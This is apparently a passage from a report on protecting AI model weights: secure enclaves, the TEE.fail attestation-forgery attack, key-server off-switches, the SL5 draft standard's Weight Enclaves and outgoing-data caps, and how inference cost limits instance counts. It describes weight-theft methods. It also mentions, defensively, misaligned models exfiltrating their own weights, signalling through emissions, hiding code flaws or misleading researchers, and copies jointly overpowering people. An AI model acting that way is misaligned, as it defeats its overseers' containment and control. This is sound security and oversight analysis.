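Security specialists would like secure enclaves to be used more widely. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among measures to make AI more secure, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which advises AI companies on security, though outside reviewers checked the work for bias.

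### Licences for single devices

An enclave scheme can approve every genuine chip of a certain type, or only a list of individual chips. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes a standard for the stricter version. Companies would train models centrally but run them on customers' own computers, from laptops to office servers. Each computer would register with the developer, prove its identity and receive a licence containing the model key, encrypted so that only that computer's security hardware could open it. If somebody copied the model and the licence to another computer, neither would work.

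When a safety fix changes only 2% to 5% of the weights, the scheme would let the developer send just the changes. For the 140-gigabyte model that Vinjam and Narukulla use as an example, the download would be 3 to 7 gigabytes. They also describe signed certificates that record which model produced an answer. These records could matter in a dispute over harm.

The proposal is weakest after the licence opens. Many of the computers would rely on a Trusted Platform Module, a small chip that stores keys but cannot run a model, so the decrypted weights would go into the computer's ordinary memory, where a determined owner might be able to read them. Vinjam and Narukulla are independent researchers, and Vinjam has applied for patents on parts of the system.

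In 2024, computer scientists worked out a looser kind of lock that needs no key. A developer can adjust the weights so that the model stops working properly when someone compresses it to fit cheaper hardware, or so that it depends on a peculiarity of one type of chip, such as the number of clock cycles the chip takes to do arithmetic. These locks barely slow the model down. But a skilled thief with enough compute could retrain the weights to run elsewhere, so the locks would be useful mainly against casual copying.

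### TEE.fail

In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed that somebody with physical access to a server could forge its attestations. The researchers recorded the encrypted data passing between a server's processor and its memory, using second-hand equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of a similar set-up at about $170,000. The encryption always turned the same data into the same scrambled text, and the resulting patterns let them recover a signing key from an Intel server that had all its security updates. With that key, they could sign a statement that a program was running in a genuine enclave when it was unprotected.

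They also got past Nvidia's check without breaking into an accelerator. Once they could forge the main processor's statement, they presented a genuine Nvidia statement from a different computer as their own. AMD's latest server processors were vulnerable to the same kind of eavesdropping.

For a locked model, a forged statement could be enough to obtain the model key. If the key server accepts any genuine chip of the right type, a thief can buy a server, extract its signing key at home, get the encrypted weights and request the model key. The thief does not need to go near the machine that runs the model, and the key server's log would show an ordinary request from an approved machine.

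Unlike most secrets, decrypted model weights keep their value after the owner learns that someone has stolen them. A bank can cancel a stolen card, and a company can change its passwords. A chip manufacturer can withdraw its approval of a stolen signing key so that key servers refuse it, but the thief can still use any weights already decrypted. Giving every machine a different model key would not help either, because each key unlocks the same weights.

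The danger therefore grows with the number of sites. If each of n sites has an independent chance p of leaking the weights in a given year, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each site has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a theft, the chance of at least one theft is about 1% across ten sites and about 63% across a thousand. The damage is limited because the thief still needs expensive hardware and open-weight models may catch up within a year.

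The manufacturers treat physical attacks such as TEE.fail as outside the scope of their products' protection. Intel restates this position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD takes the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says that it plans no fix. Nvidia's guide also excludes physical attacks, and Cohere's *Security Model* lists them among the remaining risks. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier concedes that the attacks need physical access but objects that "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

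Who is right depends on where the server is. A developer that rents machines from Amazon or Google can reasonably count on the cloud company to keep strangers away from the hardware, and the enclave then adds protection against hackers and most dishonest employees. When the server belongs to the customer, the enclave has to keep out the customer, who has full physical access to the machine. Nvidia's reference design covers this second situation. Its table of responsibilities states that the company operating the machine should not be able to read the weights, but the guide does not cover physical attacks, which that company is best placed to carry out.

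Existing processors apparently can't be repaired, since Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change how its current chips encrypt memory. Intel's earlier enclaves used stronger encryption but covered only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server versions cover up to a terabyte. Large models need the larger memory, and Chuang and colleagues say that combining it with the stronger encryption will take more research.

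Some services have begun to check a processor's location or accept only individual processors known to be in secure buildings. A signing key extracted from a server in someone's garage would then be useless. This is a sensible fix for cloud data centres, but it makes the lock depend on physical security again. It also does little to stop a customer from attacking an approved machine in the customer's own building.

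Jain and colleagues point out another weakness of accelerators: even in protected mode, the weights sit unencrypted in the accelerator's own memory, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. Access controls stop other software from reading them but might not stop someone who probes the hardware. *CloakLM* shuffles the weights around in memory so that a stolen snapshot would be hard to reassemble, and it caused little loss of speed in tests on Llama and Qwen models. Its stated aim is "cost imposition, not secrecy". It is less clear how accelerators would hold up against a state's intelligence service, and designers of the strictest security standards assume that they would need further protection.

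Some attacks work without physical access to the data centre. Unmitigated Risk's timeline includes CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack on AMD's enclaves, and HyperTheft, which extracted model weights in 2024 by observing patterns in encrypted memory. Manufacturers can fix some of these flaws with updates. The verifier can then refuse machines that haven't installed the updates, if the developer keeps its list of approved versions current.

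### Who controls the key

A developer could use enclaves to offer its models in countries where it would not risk leaving an unprotected copy. *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a prototype built by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and the start-up Mithril Security. The prototype lets a model's owner lease it to a borrower, who runs it on their own machines but cannot read the weights. The owner gets a trustworthy record of usage and can shut the model down with an off-switch that the borrower cannot remove. The institute imagines the United States leasing advanced models to its allies on these terms. The prototype ran on ordinary Intel processors, which were too slow for practical use, and its makers acknowledged that they had not dealt with some hardware attacks.

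After TEE.fail, such a lease looks safest with a government that would probably not steal the model anyway, because a hostile government would have plenty of time to take the server apart. Leasing could still be better than handing over the file, because the borrower would have to break the lock deliberately, probably in breach of an agreement, and might fail.

A developer can use the key server as an off-switch of this kind by refusing to release the model key, so that the machine cannot load the model the next time it starts. This would not stop a model that is already running, so the program in the enclave also has to request permission at regular intervals and stop if it receives none. If permission must be renewed daily, a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw could shut down every locked copy within a day. But a fault at the key server, or a cut cable, would also stop the model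 in every hospital that used it.

The same switch would work in a dispute over price, or if the developer's government ordered it to cut off a foreign customer. Even with the machine in its basement, the hospital would depend on the supplier almost as much as if it rented the model over the internet. Unlike the supplier, the hospital could always unplug the machine, which would protect it from a misbehaving model but not from losing a model it needs.

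A regulator could use the lock as well. Nvidia's guide separates the body that approves the release of keys from the model's developer and the machine's operator, so in principle a public agency could fill that role. It could approve only versions that had passed a safety test, cap the number of machines, or require a filter in the enclave's program. The filter would matter because a developer that cannot see the questions cannot watch for misuse or notice a customer collecting answers to train a rival model. But the agency would control only models whose developers had locked them, since an accelerator with a secure enclave will also run any open-weight model its owner chooses. Attestation can also show which program is running, but not what people do with its answers.

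Customers who fear being cut off could ask for shared control of the key. Cryptographers have long known how to divide a key into three parts so that any two are enough to use it. The developer, the customer and a neutral third party could each hold one. If the developer refused to renew the key over a contract dispute, the customer and the third party could keep the model running. They could also keep it running if the developer wanted to shut it down because it seemed dangerous, so the third party would have to be able to judge quickly whether the danger was real.

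## The SL5 draft standard: keeping a model's weights in one building

An attack like TEE.fail requires physical access to the server. A developer can make that very difficult by keeping its weights in a few guarded buildings. It can also limit how fast data leaves those buildings, so that even a thief who gets in unnoticed would need years to send a model out. In March 2026, a group that includes security engineers from leading AI companies published a draft standard based on this approach.

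### RAND's five security levels

The draft is named after Security Level 5 (SL5), the top level of a scale in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level is the protection a developer needs against one class of attacker. RAND interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and asked the experts which attackers could carry out each.

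| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and dishonest insiders |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence services, in most of their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of the few operations they treat as top priorities |

At SL4, hardware has to limit how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights, and an attacker has to get through four independent layers of security. SL5 requires eight layers. It also requires the stored weights to be on a network with no connection to the outside world, although RAND made an exception for copies that are serving customers.

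RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that no company could protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states. Developing the missing measures might take five years. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the top two. Some thought SL3 would be enough to stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a major state's top-priority operation.

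### How secure the labs are now

There is little public information about how well AI companies protect their weights. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of the leaders of the group behind the draft, estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 or approaching SL3, while a few might have started on SL4 and some were much further behind. Researchers' laptops still sometimes held weights. This personal estimate is now a year and a half old. More recently, *Securing AI from exfiltration*, by the newsletter writer multipliercg, reported that the labs' security teams were strengthening their protection but trying not to slow development.

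At least one leading model has already leaked. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within days someone posted them online. RAND counts a 2024 leak from the French company Mistral as a possible second case.

A more recent breach involved Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October 2026 the company discovered that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. Its first public notice, three days later, reported no sign that customers' models were affected. On 24 October intruders got in again through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines. When Fireworks updated its notice on 9 November, it acknowledged that intruders had accessed unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks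 AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) links this access to the first breach.

The intruders probably wanted access to running models rather than a copy of the weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes a well-known criminal group that was out for money, and Fireworks connects the attack to a wave of "LLMjacking", in which thieves steal the credentials a company uses to run AI models and resell the access. Investigators at Google have seen victims billed more than $100,000 in a day. A weights file is much less useful to criminals like these, because they want models that run at somebody else's expense.

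Half-trained customer models are also worth far less than a leading lab's best model, so the theft may have done little damage. But the intruders did not need advanced techniques to reach the weights. Stolen credentials and poorly protected suppliers are both on RAND's list, and a month passed before Fireworks disclosed that any weights were involved. A defence that relied on noticing the theft in time would not have helped much. According to 杨, Fireworks has since moved some training to an isolated environment. This is a small step towards the draft standard.

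### The attacker in the draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wrote the draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. The people thanked do not necessarily endorse the draft, and no company has to follow it.

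Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, whose knowledge is years ahead of anything public. The attacker can work for years, spend up to $1 billion and use access that its government has built up over decades. A state might make that effort to steal a model that can do AI research by itself, because the model could help it build better ones. Thiergart and colleagues intend the standard mainly for labs close to automating their own research.

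The SL5 draft standard aims to make it possible for labs to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A lab would make the slow preparations in advance and could then switch to full SL5 security within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, and leaves many ordinary security measures to later versions.

### Inside a Weight Enclave

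The draft describes two nested networks. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Staff use it for research, and it can link several sites over encrypted lines. The SL5 Network contains one or more Weight Enclaves, the groups of machines that hold the weights. A Weight Enclave is much larger than the secure enclave inside a processor, though its chips would need similar protections.

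Each Weight Enclave has to fit in one facility. A developer can have several in different places but may not connect them directly by network. To copy a model between them, staff have to carry the encrypted weights on a physical drive. The developer can still make as many copies as it likes, but each one requires a deliberate act by people the company has vetted. At least two people have to authorise any operation on the weights, which should also make it easier to find out who was responsible for a copy.

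The buildings follow US rules for rooms where officials handle the most secret intelligence. They have no windows unless safety codes require them, and people enter through pairs of interlocking doors that admit one person at a time. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Metal enclosures around the racks cut radio emissions to a ten-billionth of their power, because a spy outside could learn something from the signals computers give off. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might deliberately vary those signals to communicate with the outside.

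Only code that the company has tested and signed may run in a Weight Enclave, and nobody may write and run programs there interactively. These rules would seriously hinder research if they applied everywhere, so code that a model writes for an experiment runs on a confined machine elsewhere in the SL5 Network, where it cannot access the weights.

### The cap on outgoing data

Everything that leaves a Weight Enclave over the network passes through hardware that limits the number of bytes per second. Unlike most security measures, which fail if an attacker can trick or evade them, this limit would still hold if an attacker secretly controlled every computer inside. The protection relies on a model's weights being far larger than the useful output that has to leave.

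The draft leaves the limit for each organisation to set. The time a thief needs is easy to calculate:

time to send out the weights = size of the file ÷ cap

A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. Copying it out of the building would take about 23 days at one megabyte per second, and more than six years at ten kilobytes per second.

The same line has to carry the model's legitimate output. English text takes about four bytes per token, so ten kilobytes per second is about 2,500 tokens per second. If each instance produces 50 tokens per second, the line can carry the output of 50 instances.

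| Outgoing data per second | Time to send 2 terabytes | Time to send 626 gigabytes | Instances at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobytes | 6.3 years | 2 years | 50 |
| 1 megabyte | 23 days | 7 days | 5,000 |
| 880 megabytes | 38 minutes | 12 minutes | 4.4 million |

The table includes a 626-gigabyte column because a thief would probably compress the weights first. TrustList's directory entry for Ergo gives that size for the four-bit version, which has 1.1 trillion weights. A developer should therefore set its cap for the smallest version of the model that still works well, rather than for the original file. Keeping a 626-gigabyte file in the building for a year would require a cap of about 20 kilobytes per second, which is enough for 100 instances.

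Six years is much longer than a stolen model would stay valuable, given how quickly open-weight models catch up. A thief would also find it hard to use the whole line, because the legitimate output would stop and somebody would investigate. Using a tenth of the slower line would be less conspicuous, but the theft would then take more than sixty years.

The bottom row of the table represents a large public service that sends out, say, 19 trillion tokens a day. At four bytes each, that is 76 terabytes a day, or about 880 megabytes per second. At that rate, the service sends out as much data as the two-terabyte model contains about every 40 minutes. A cap on outgoing data high enough to serve its customers would therefore also let a thief take the weights within hours.

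Changing the cap does not solve this problem, because a higher cap helps customers and thieves equally. The model's weights take up two terabytes, the size of about 500 billion tokens of text. At any cap, a thief using the whole line can steal the model in the time the line takes to carry 500 billion tokens. The cap therefore gives good protection only if users can wait years for that much text.

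Dividing the service among many buildings helps somewhat. With 100 sites, each would take about two and a half days, instead of 40 minutes, to send out as much data as the weights contain. But every site would hold a full copy of the weights, so the developer would have to guard 100 buildings against an attacker who needs to get into only one.

A tight cap therefore suits a model that a lab uses internally, but not one that it serves to the public on a large scale. This may explain part of the disagreement among RAND's experts, who had what RAND calls a "heated debate" about limiting output. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. Both views are reasonable if the first group had a research lab in mind and the second a chatbot with millions of users. Thiergart had already asked in 2025 whether a lab could keep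 serving models to users at all under SL5.

A lab can get more from a narrow line in several ways. Models often write long passages of reasoning before they answer. If nine-tenths of an instance's output is reasoning that nobody outside needs, not sending it would let the slower line serve 500 instances instead of 50. The enclave can also combine results before sending them. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the protected model could send out only a general plan for an experiment and leave a weaker model outside to write the code. The cap does not affect instances whose work stays inside the enclave, so their number depends on the chips in the building.

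### What a cap does not stop

Some secrets are small enough to pass through even a very tight cap. Thiergart points out that a new training method may take only a few lines of code, which could be sent out in a fraction of a second at ten kilobytes per second. An engineer could also remember them. A rival state that learned the method would still have to pay for the training, but it could skip much of the research. Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 to protect these secrets too, mainly by isolating the outer network and vetting staff.

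Outputs are also valuable to anyone who wants to imitate the model. The slower line could carry about 79 billion tokens a year, which would make a large training set for another model. These outputs would normally stay on the SL5 Network, so an outsider would have to steal them from there.

The cap would also apply to a misaligned model that tried to send its own weights out. If the model behaved badly without leaving, the developer would know where every copy was and could shut them all down in a few hours. But the cap would not stop a model from doing harm with only a little data, such as by hiding a flaw in code or misleading the researcher who reads its answers. Version 0.1 has no measures aimed specifically at misaligned models, though later versions probably will. Thiergart does not expect any containment to hold a superintelligent model indefinitely and sees containment as a way to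 gain time.

### What SL5 would cost a lab

A lab that adopted the draft would have trouble training one model at several sites. The sites would have to keep pooling their changes to the weights, and for a trillion weights at two bytes each, every exchange would be another two terabytes. The cap meant to prevent theft would therefore block these exchanges. Thiergart and colleagues mention one speculative alternative, in which each site trains separately and staff carry the changes between sites on drives once a day. This might work for some kinds of training, but for others the lab would need a single site large enough for the whole job.

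The SL5 draft standard also leaves open whether the encrypted lines between sites in the outer network could withstand an attack by a major state. It calls for two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the data, but even that may not be enough.

Vetting and monitoring staff is also difficult. The draft divides jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the top level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and even they must be with at least one other person. The company would question them using a form based on the one for US government security clearances and screen them again every 13 months. But a private employer can check only the records the law lets it see, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough to catch someone recruited by a foreign intelligence service. Laws in California and Illinois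 may also restrict how closely a company can monitor its employees.

Government clearances would be more thorough, but Thiergart considers them too slow for AI companies, which rely heavily on engineers who are not US citizens. Few of those engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert, so the draft lets a lab connect an office in a city such as San Francisco to the SL5 Network if the office meets the same building rules.

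The chips the draft calls for are not yet available. Accelerators would have to block the rest of the server from reaching their memory without relying on other hardware, encrypt the data they exchange and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for part of this, and Nvidia does not guarantee that they resist tampering. There is also no standard defence against an intruder who leaks data by running permitted, individually harmless operations in a certain order. Manufacturers have to design in such protections years before a chip goes on sale, so a lab that wants them by 2028 has to negotiate with its suppliers now. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure the chips will be ready in time.

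Data coming into the building is also a risk. A lab needs a constant supply of text and code from outside, and an attacker could plant material in it that gives the model a hidden flaw during training. Under the draft, the lab would hold all incoming data in a separate area until software has screened it, and people would check anything suspicious. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no current screening method reliably catches a skilled attacker's work, so an attacker who cannot get the weights out might still be able to sabotage the model.

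A lab that kept its best model in a Weight Enclave would give up most of the revenue it could earn from public access to that model. Thiergart and colleagues expect this loss to matter less as labs come to earn more from models that do research than from models that serve customers. They may be right, but the lab would have to pay for the buildings, guards and special chips before finding out. Meanwhile, it could sell access to weaker models, which the draft allows it to run outside the enclave.

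Solving several of these problems may require government involvement. RAND expected that reaching SL5 would probably take help from national security agencies, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to develop the missing hardware, software, vetting and facilities. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, but Thiergart and colleagues ask whether that gives real assurance compared with government accreditation. A company has an incentive to approve its own buildings. But if a lab depended on a government to clear its staff and accredit its buildings, that government could halt the lab's work by withdrawing either approval.

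## Models that are costly to run: how many instances the chips allow

An owner who keeps a model in a guarded building can still start as many instances there as the chips allow. The more compute the model needs for each task, the fewer instances the same chips can run. This limit arises without anyone building a safeguard, and it applies to the developer as well as to anyone who steals the model.

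### Counting the instances

The basic calculation is a division:

instances = compute available for inference ÷ compute one instance uses

The number of instances that a set of chips can run is easiest to calculate from the tokens they produce. The large public service in the SL5 example produced 19 trillion tokens a day, enough for 4.4 million instances at 50 tokens a second each. The same chips could run 2.2 million instances at twice the speed and do the same amount of work, so a count of instances means little unless the speed is also given.

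The figure of 19 trillion tokens is Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's daily output in October 2025, which it worked out in two ways. The first was based on hardware. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for inference, enough for some 10²⁵ calculations a day, and GPT-5 needed 100 billion to 600 billion calculations per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second was based on usage. People sent ChatGPT about four billion messages a day at roughly 4,000 tokens each, and business customers' software added perhaps a quarter to that, which makes 20 trillion tokens a day.

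Converting tokens into human work is harder. One approach starts from the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If a GPT-5 token accomplished as much as a human one, OpenAI could have matched the output of 80 million workers. A second approach starts from the number of tokens GPT-5 uses to complete a task. In tests by the evaluation group METR, it used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a programmer an hour. At that rate, a working day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and the same chips could match 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and estimated a median of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do.

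Some earlier estimates divided a company's compute by the computing power of a human brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second, OpenAI's chips would have matched only about 100,000 brains.

A year later, Li and Bye (2026) made a new worldwide estimate for Epoch AI in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 to 2027, because the supply of this component limits production of AI chips. They worked out how many top Nvidia chips, or equivalents, manufacturers could build with that memory, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running a leading model at the same time. Because agents can run around the clock, they would work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could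 run about 1.9 billion agents using the much cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Those totals apply only if all the chips run nothing but agents. When Li and Bye estimate what the agents might earn, they assume that only 20% of the compute serves paying customers. That share would support about 7 to 34 million agents on leading models.

The best-known estimate in discussions of AI risk comes from *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* (2022) by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Training takes far more computation than running one copy for a year, so a developer that has just finished training already has the chips to run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky argued that this many AIs with a shared hostile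 aim could overpower people without being cleverer than them.

Epoch AI's 2025 median is dozens of times lower than Karnofsky's figure, partly because he assumed a much larger training run than any that had taken place. The 2026 range of 140 to 700 million includes his figure, but it is based on the combined chips of many companies running different models. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* raises the further objection that a developer using all its training chips to run copies would have none left to train its next model. The gain from switching would also be limited, because Epoch AI estimated that 44% of OpenAI's compute was already going to inference. Moving every other chip over would raise 7 million digital workers to about 16 million.

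### Why long tasks use so much

The compute one instance uses depends on the length of its task as well as the size of the model. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) examines this in detail for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights. To generate the next token in a batch of sessions, the chips read the weights once for the whole batch, but they must also read a separate record of the text so far for each session. That record grows as the model reads and writes more text.

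A rack of 72 Nvidia chips reaches its maximum total output at about 870 simultaneous sessions if requests are 8,000 tokens long, and at about 130 if they are 25,000. Epoch AI estimates that all the Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token requests, but only 500 million with 128,000-token requests. At 35 tokens a second for each user, about the slowest speed people will tolerate, that is enough for at most 570 million instances with the shorter requests or 14 million with the longer ones. Longer requests can therefore reduce the number of instances by a factor of 40 with the same model on the same chips.

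### Ord's argument

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025) that AI development was heading towards fewer and costlier instances. In October the research organisation GovAI published a more cautious version of the argument, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025).

Labs had been improving their models mainly by spending more on pre-training, the text-prediction stage of training. By late 2024, people inside the labs were reporting smaller gains from this. OpenAI had meanwhile shown that its o1 model scored steadily higher on a hard mathematics test the more it reasoned before answering. If labs relied on this method, they would pay for better performance every time somebody used the model, instead of once during training.

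The Forethought essay offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Using a hundred times as much compute on each task adds two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of inference, equivalent to 1.4 orders of magnitude of pre-training. The model should then perform as if it had received about 25 times as much pre-training.

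If a model needs more compute for each task, the developer can run fewer instances on the same chips. At a hundred times as much compute per task, the chips can do only 1% as many tasks at once, and OpenAI's 7 million digital workers would become 70,000. The developer could instead keep the same number of instances and run each one a hundred times more slowly, but total work would fall by the same amount.

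The figure of 1% probably overstates the difference from an equally capable model that relied on pre-training. According to the essay's appendix, developers usually divide extra pre-training compute between more weights and more data. A 25-fold increase in that compute would mean about five times as many weights, and each token would take about five times as much compute to produce. The model that reasons for longer would therefore run in about 5% as many instances as the model with more pre-training.

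Ord also expected the first human-level systems to be expensive. According to Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 could do for $1 to $10 the debugging that a programmer might earn $50 to $100 for in an hour. If a more capable model needed a hundred times the compute, the same work would cost $100 to $1,000, and most employers would keep the programmer. Under earlier trends, human-level systems would have been cheap enough for a lab to put them to work at once and spend the profits on chips to run more. At these prices, a lab could not do that, so researchers and governments might have time to examine such a system before it changed the economy.

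This would benefit safety, but it is easy to exaggerate how much. Epoch AI's range for the number of digital workers runs from 400,000 to 300 million, a factor of 750, so the uncertainty about the starting number is larger than the hundredfold cut that Ord describes. Even 70,000 workers could do a great deal in one field, given that Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the leading AI labs at around 10,000. A lab short of compute would probably give its own research priority over customers. The forecasting project AI 2027 assumed something like this. In its *Compute Forecast*, a leading company uses 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. Costly inference would therefore do more to protect the wider job market than to prevent a lab from automating AI research.

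High running costs would also make the ability of the AI people can use depend on how much they can pay. For a while, a student and a bank could buy much the same chatbot. By 2025, OpenAI was charging ten times the price of its standard subscription for access to the version that used the most inference.

Laws that use training compute to decide which models to regulate would also work less well. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Ord estimates that a model trained with 10²⁴, below both thresholds, could perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much inference compute on each task. Ord would keep the thresholds because the most capable models still need a lot of training, but wants regulators to judge a model by what it can do with a large amount of inference compute.

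### What a thief would save

The most relevant part of the argument for security concerns the value of stolen weights. The appendix to the Forethought essay gives a way to compare the training cost that a thief avoids with the cost of running the model, leaving out the later stages of training:

total compute ≈ (weights × training tokens) + (answers × weights × tokens per answer)

For a GPT-4-class model, it suggests roughly a trillion weights, ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer, so training takes about 10²⁵ units of compute. The table gives the share of the total compute a thief would save by stealing the weights, first with answers of ordinary length and then with a hundred times as much inference.

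| Answers the thief wants | Saving at 1,000 tokens per answer | Saving at 100,000 tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 91% | 9% |
| 100 billion | 9% | 0.1% |

A company that stole a model to compete with its developer would be in one of the lower two rows. If the model needed a lot of inference, stealing it would hardly reduce the company's costs. Open-weight models are also less valuable to their recipients if they are expensive to run. Access to chips also varies by country. Mantell and Stewart report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, so far fewer instances of the same model could run in China. This is one reason governments restrict chip sales.

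The top row shows why the GovAI report is more cautious. The February essay described inference scaling as reducing the value of securing weights, and the October report added "somewhat". Someone who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon needs good answers to only a few questions, and can afford to spend heavily on each. Ord points out that inference scaling may even increase this danger, because a weaker model, given enough compute, could reach the level that person needs. More models would then be worth stealing, and more open-weight models would be dangerous. The working attacks that Epoch AI obtained from GLM-5.3 for roughly $1,000 each fit this pattern. Even at a hundred times the price, a state could easily afford one against an important target, though attacking every hospital in a country would become expensive.

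The report also gives a range instead of the single figure of 0.7. Ten times the inference compute may improve a model as much as three to ten times the pre-training compute, though the gains often stop after a few orders of magnitude. The gains are largest for work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and for long tasks that people solve methodically. A spending limit would therefore restrain a model more in these kinds of work than in others.

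### Prices and shortages in 2026

Much of what Ord expected had happened by 2026. Customers moved from chatbots to agents, which read files, use tools and check their own work for hours at a time. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), an Nvidia article, cites data showing that agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent sessions now make up most of the work that chips do for customers. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling their use of coding agents about every month.

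Supply did not keep up with demand. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens from a given model was growing 3.4 times a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. The demand figure is rough because it rests mainly on token counts from Google and the industry as a whole, and outsiders don't know how many of those tokens came from small models. But there were other signs of shortage. Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and offered them incentives to work at other times. Apple reportedly let some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens.

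The newest models became more expensive to use, even as the price of matching an older one fell. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5, the best model when it came out in August 2025, and about $30 for GPT-5.5 the following April. By May, customers could get roughly GPT-5's level of ability from Kimi K2.6 for $4.

Broader studies also find that the cost of a fixed level of ability is falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Epoch AI estimated a fall of 47% a quarter, or a factor of about thirteen a year, across five tests in mathematics, science and games of skill. At these rates, a task that costs a hundred times too much today would become affordable in two to three years.

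Better chips account for only a small part of this. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, an improvement of roughly 50% a year. Most of the rest presumably comes from more efficient software and smaller models that can do what larger ones used to.

The number of instances that chips can run is also growing quickly. Li combined chip sales with measurements of how well each chip runs agents, and found that capacity grew 4.6 times in one year (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Raw computing capacity grew only 2.6 times over the same period, but newer chips are especially good at running agents. Three years of growth at 4.6 times a year would multiply capacity by 97, almost enough to offset a hundredfold cut in the number of instances. At 2.6 times a year, it would take nearly five years. Nvidia's next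 generation of chips may speed up this growth. Koparkar reports that it can do up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the current generation, though this is the manufacturer's own best-case figure.

So Ord was right about the direction, but the scarcity seems to be temporary for any particular level of ability. It returns with each new model that uses more compute, then eases as chips are added and software improves. A customer who hits a usage limit is short of instances because other customers are competing for them, but the world is running more instances than ever, and that total matters more for the danger Karnofsky described. If the best models keep needing more compute per task, scarcity might give a government two or three years between the first demonstration of a dangerous ability and its cheap, widespread use, though it would do little about the first few uses.

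A limit set by chips helps oversight because anyone who knows how many chips a developer uses for inference can work out the most instances it could be running, even though the instances themselves are hard to count from outside. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced public estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference. Training a leading model works best in one enormous data centre, but instances can run in many smaller ones, which makes counting harder. Ord expects this spread to weaken both the monitoring of data centres and rules that make cloud companies identify their customers.

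### When the extra inference goes into training

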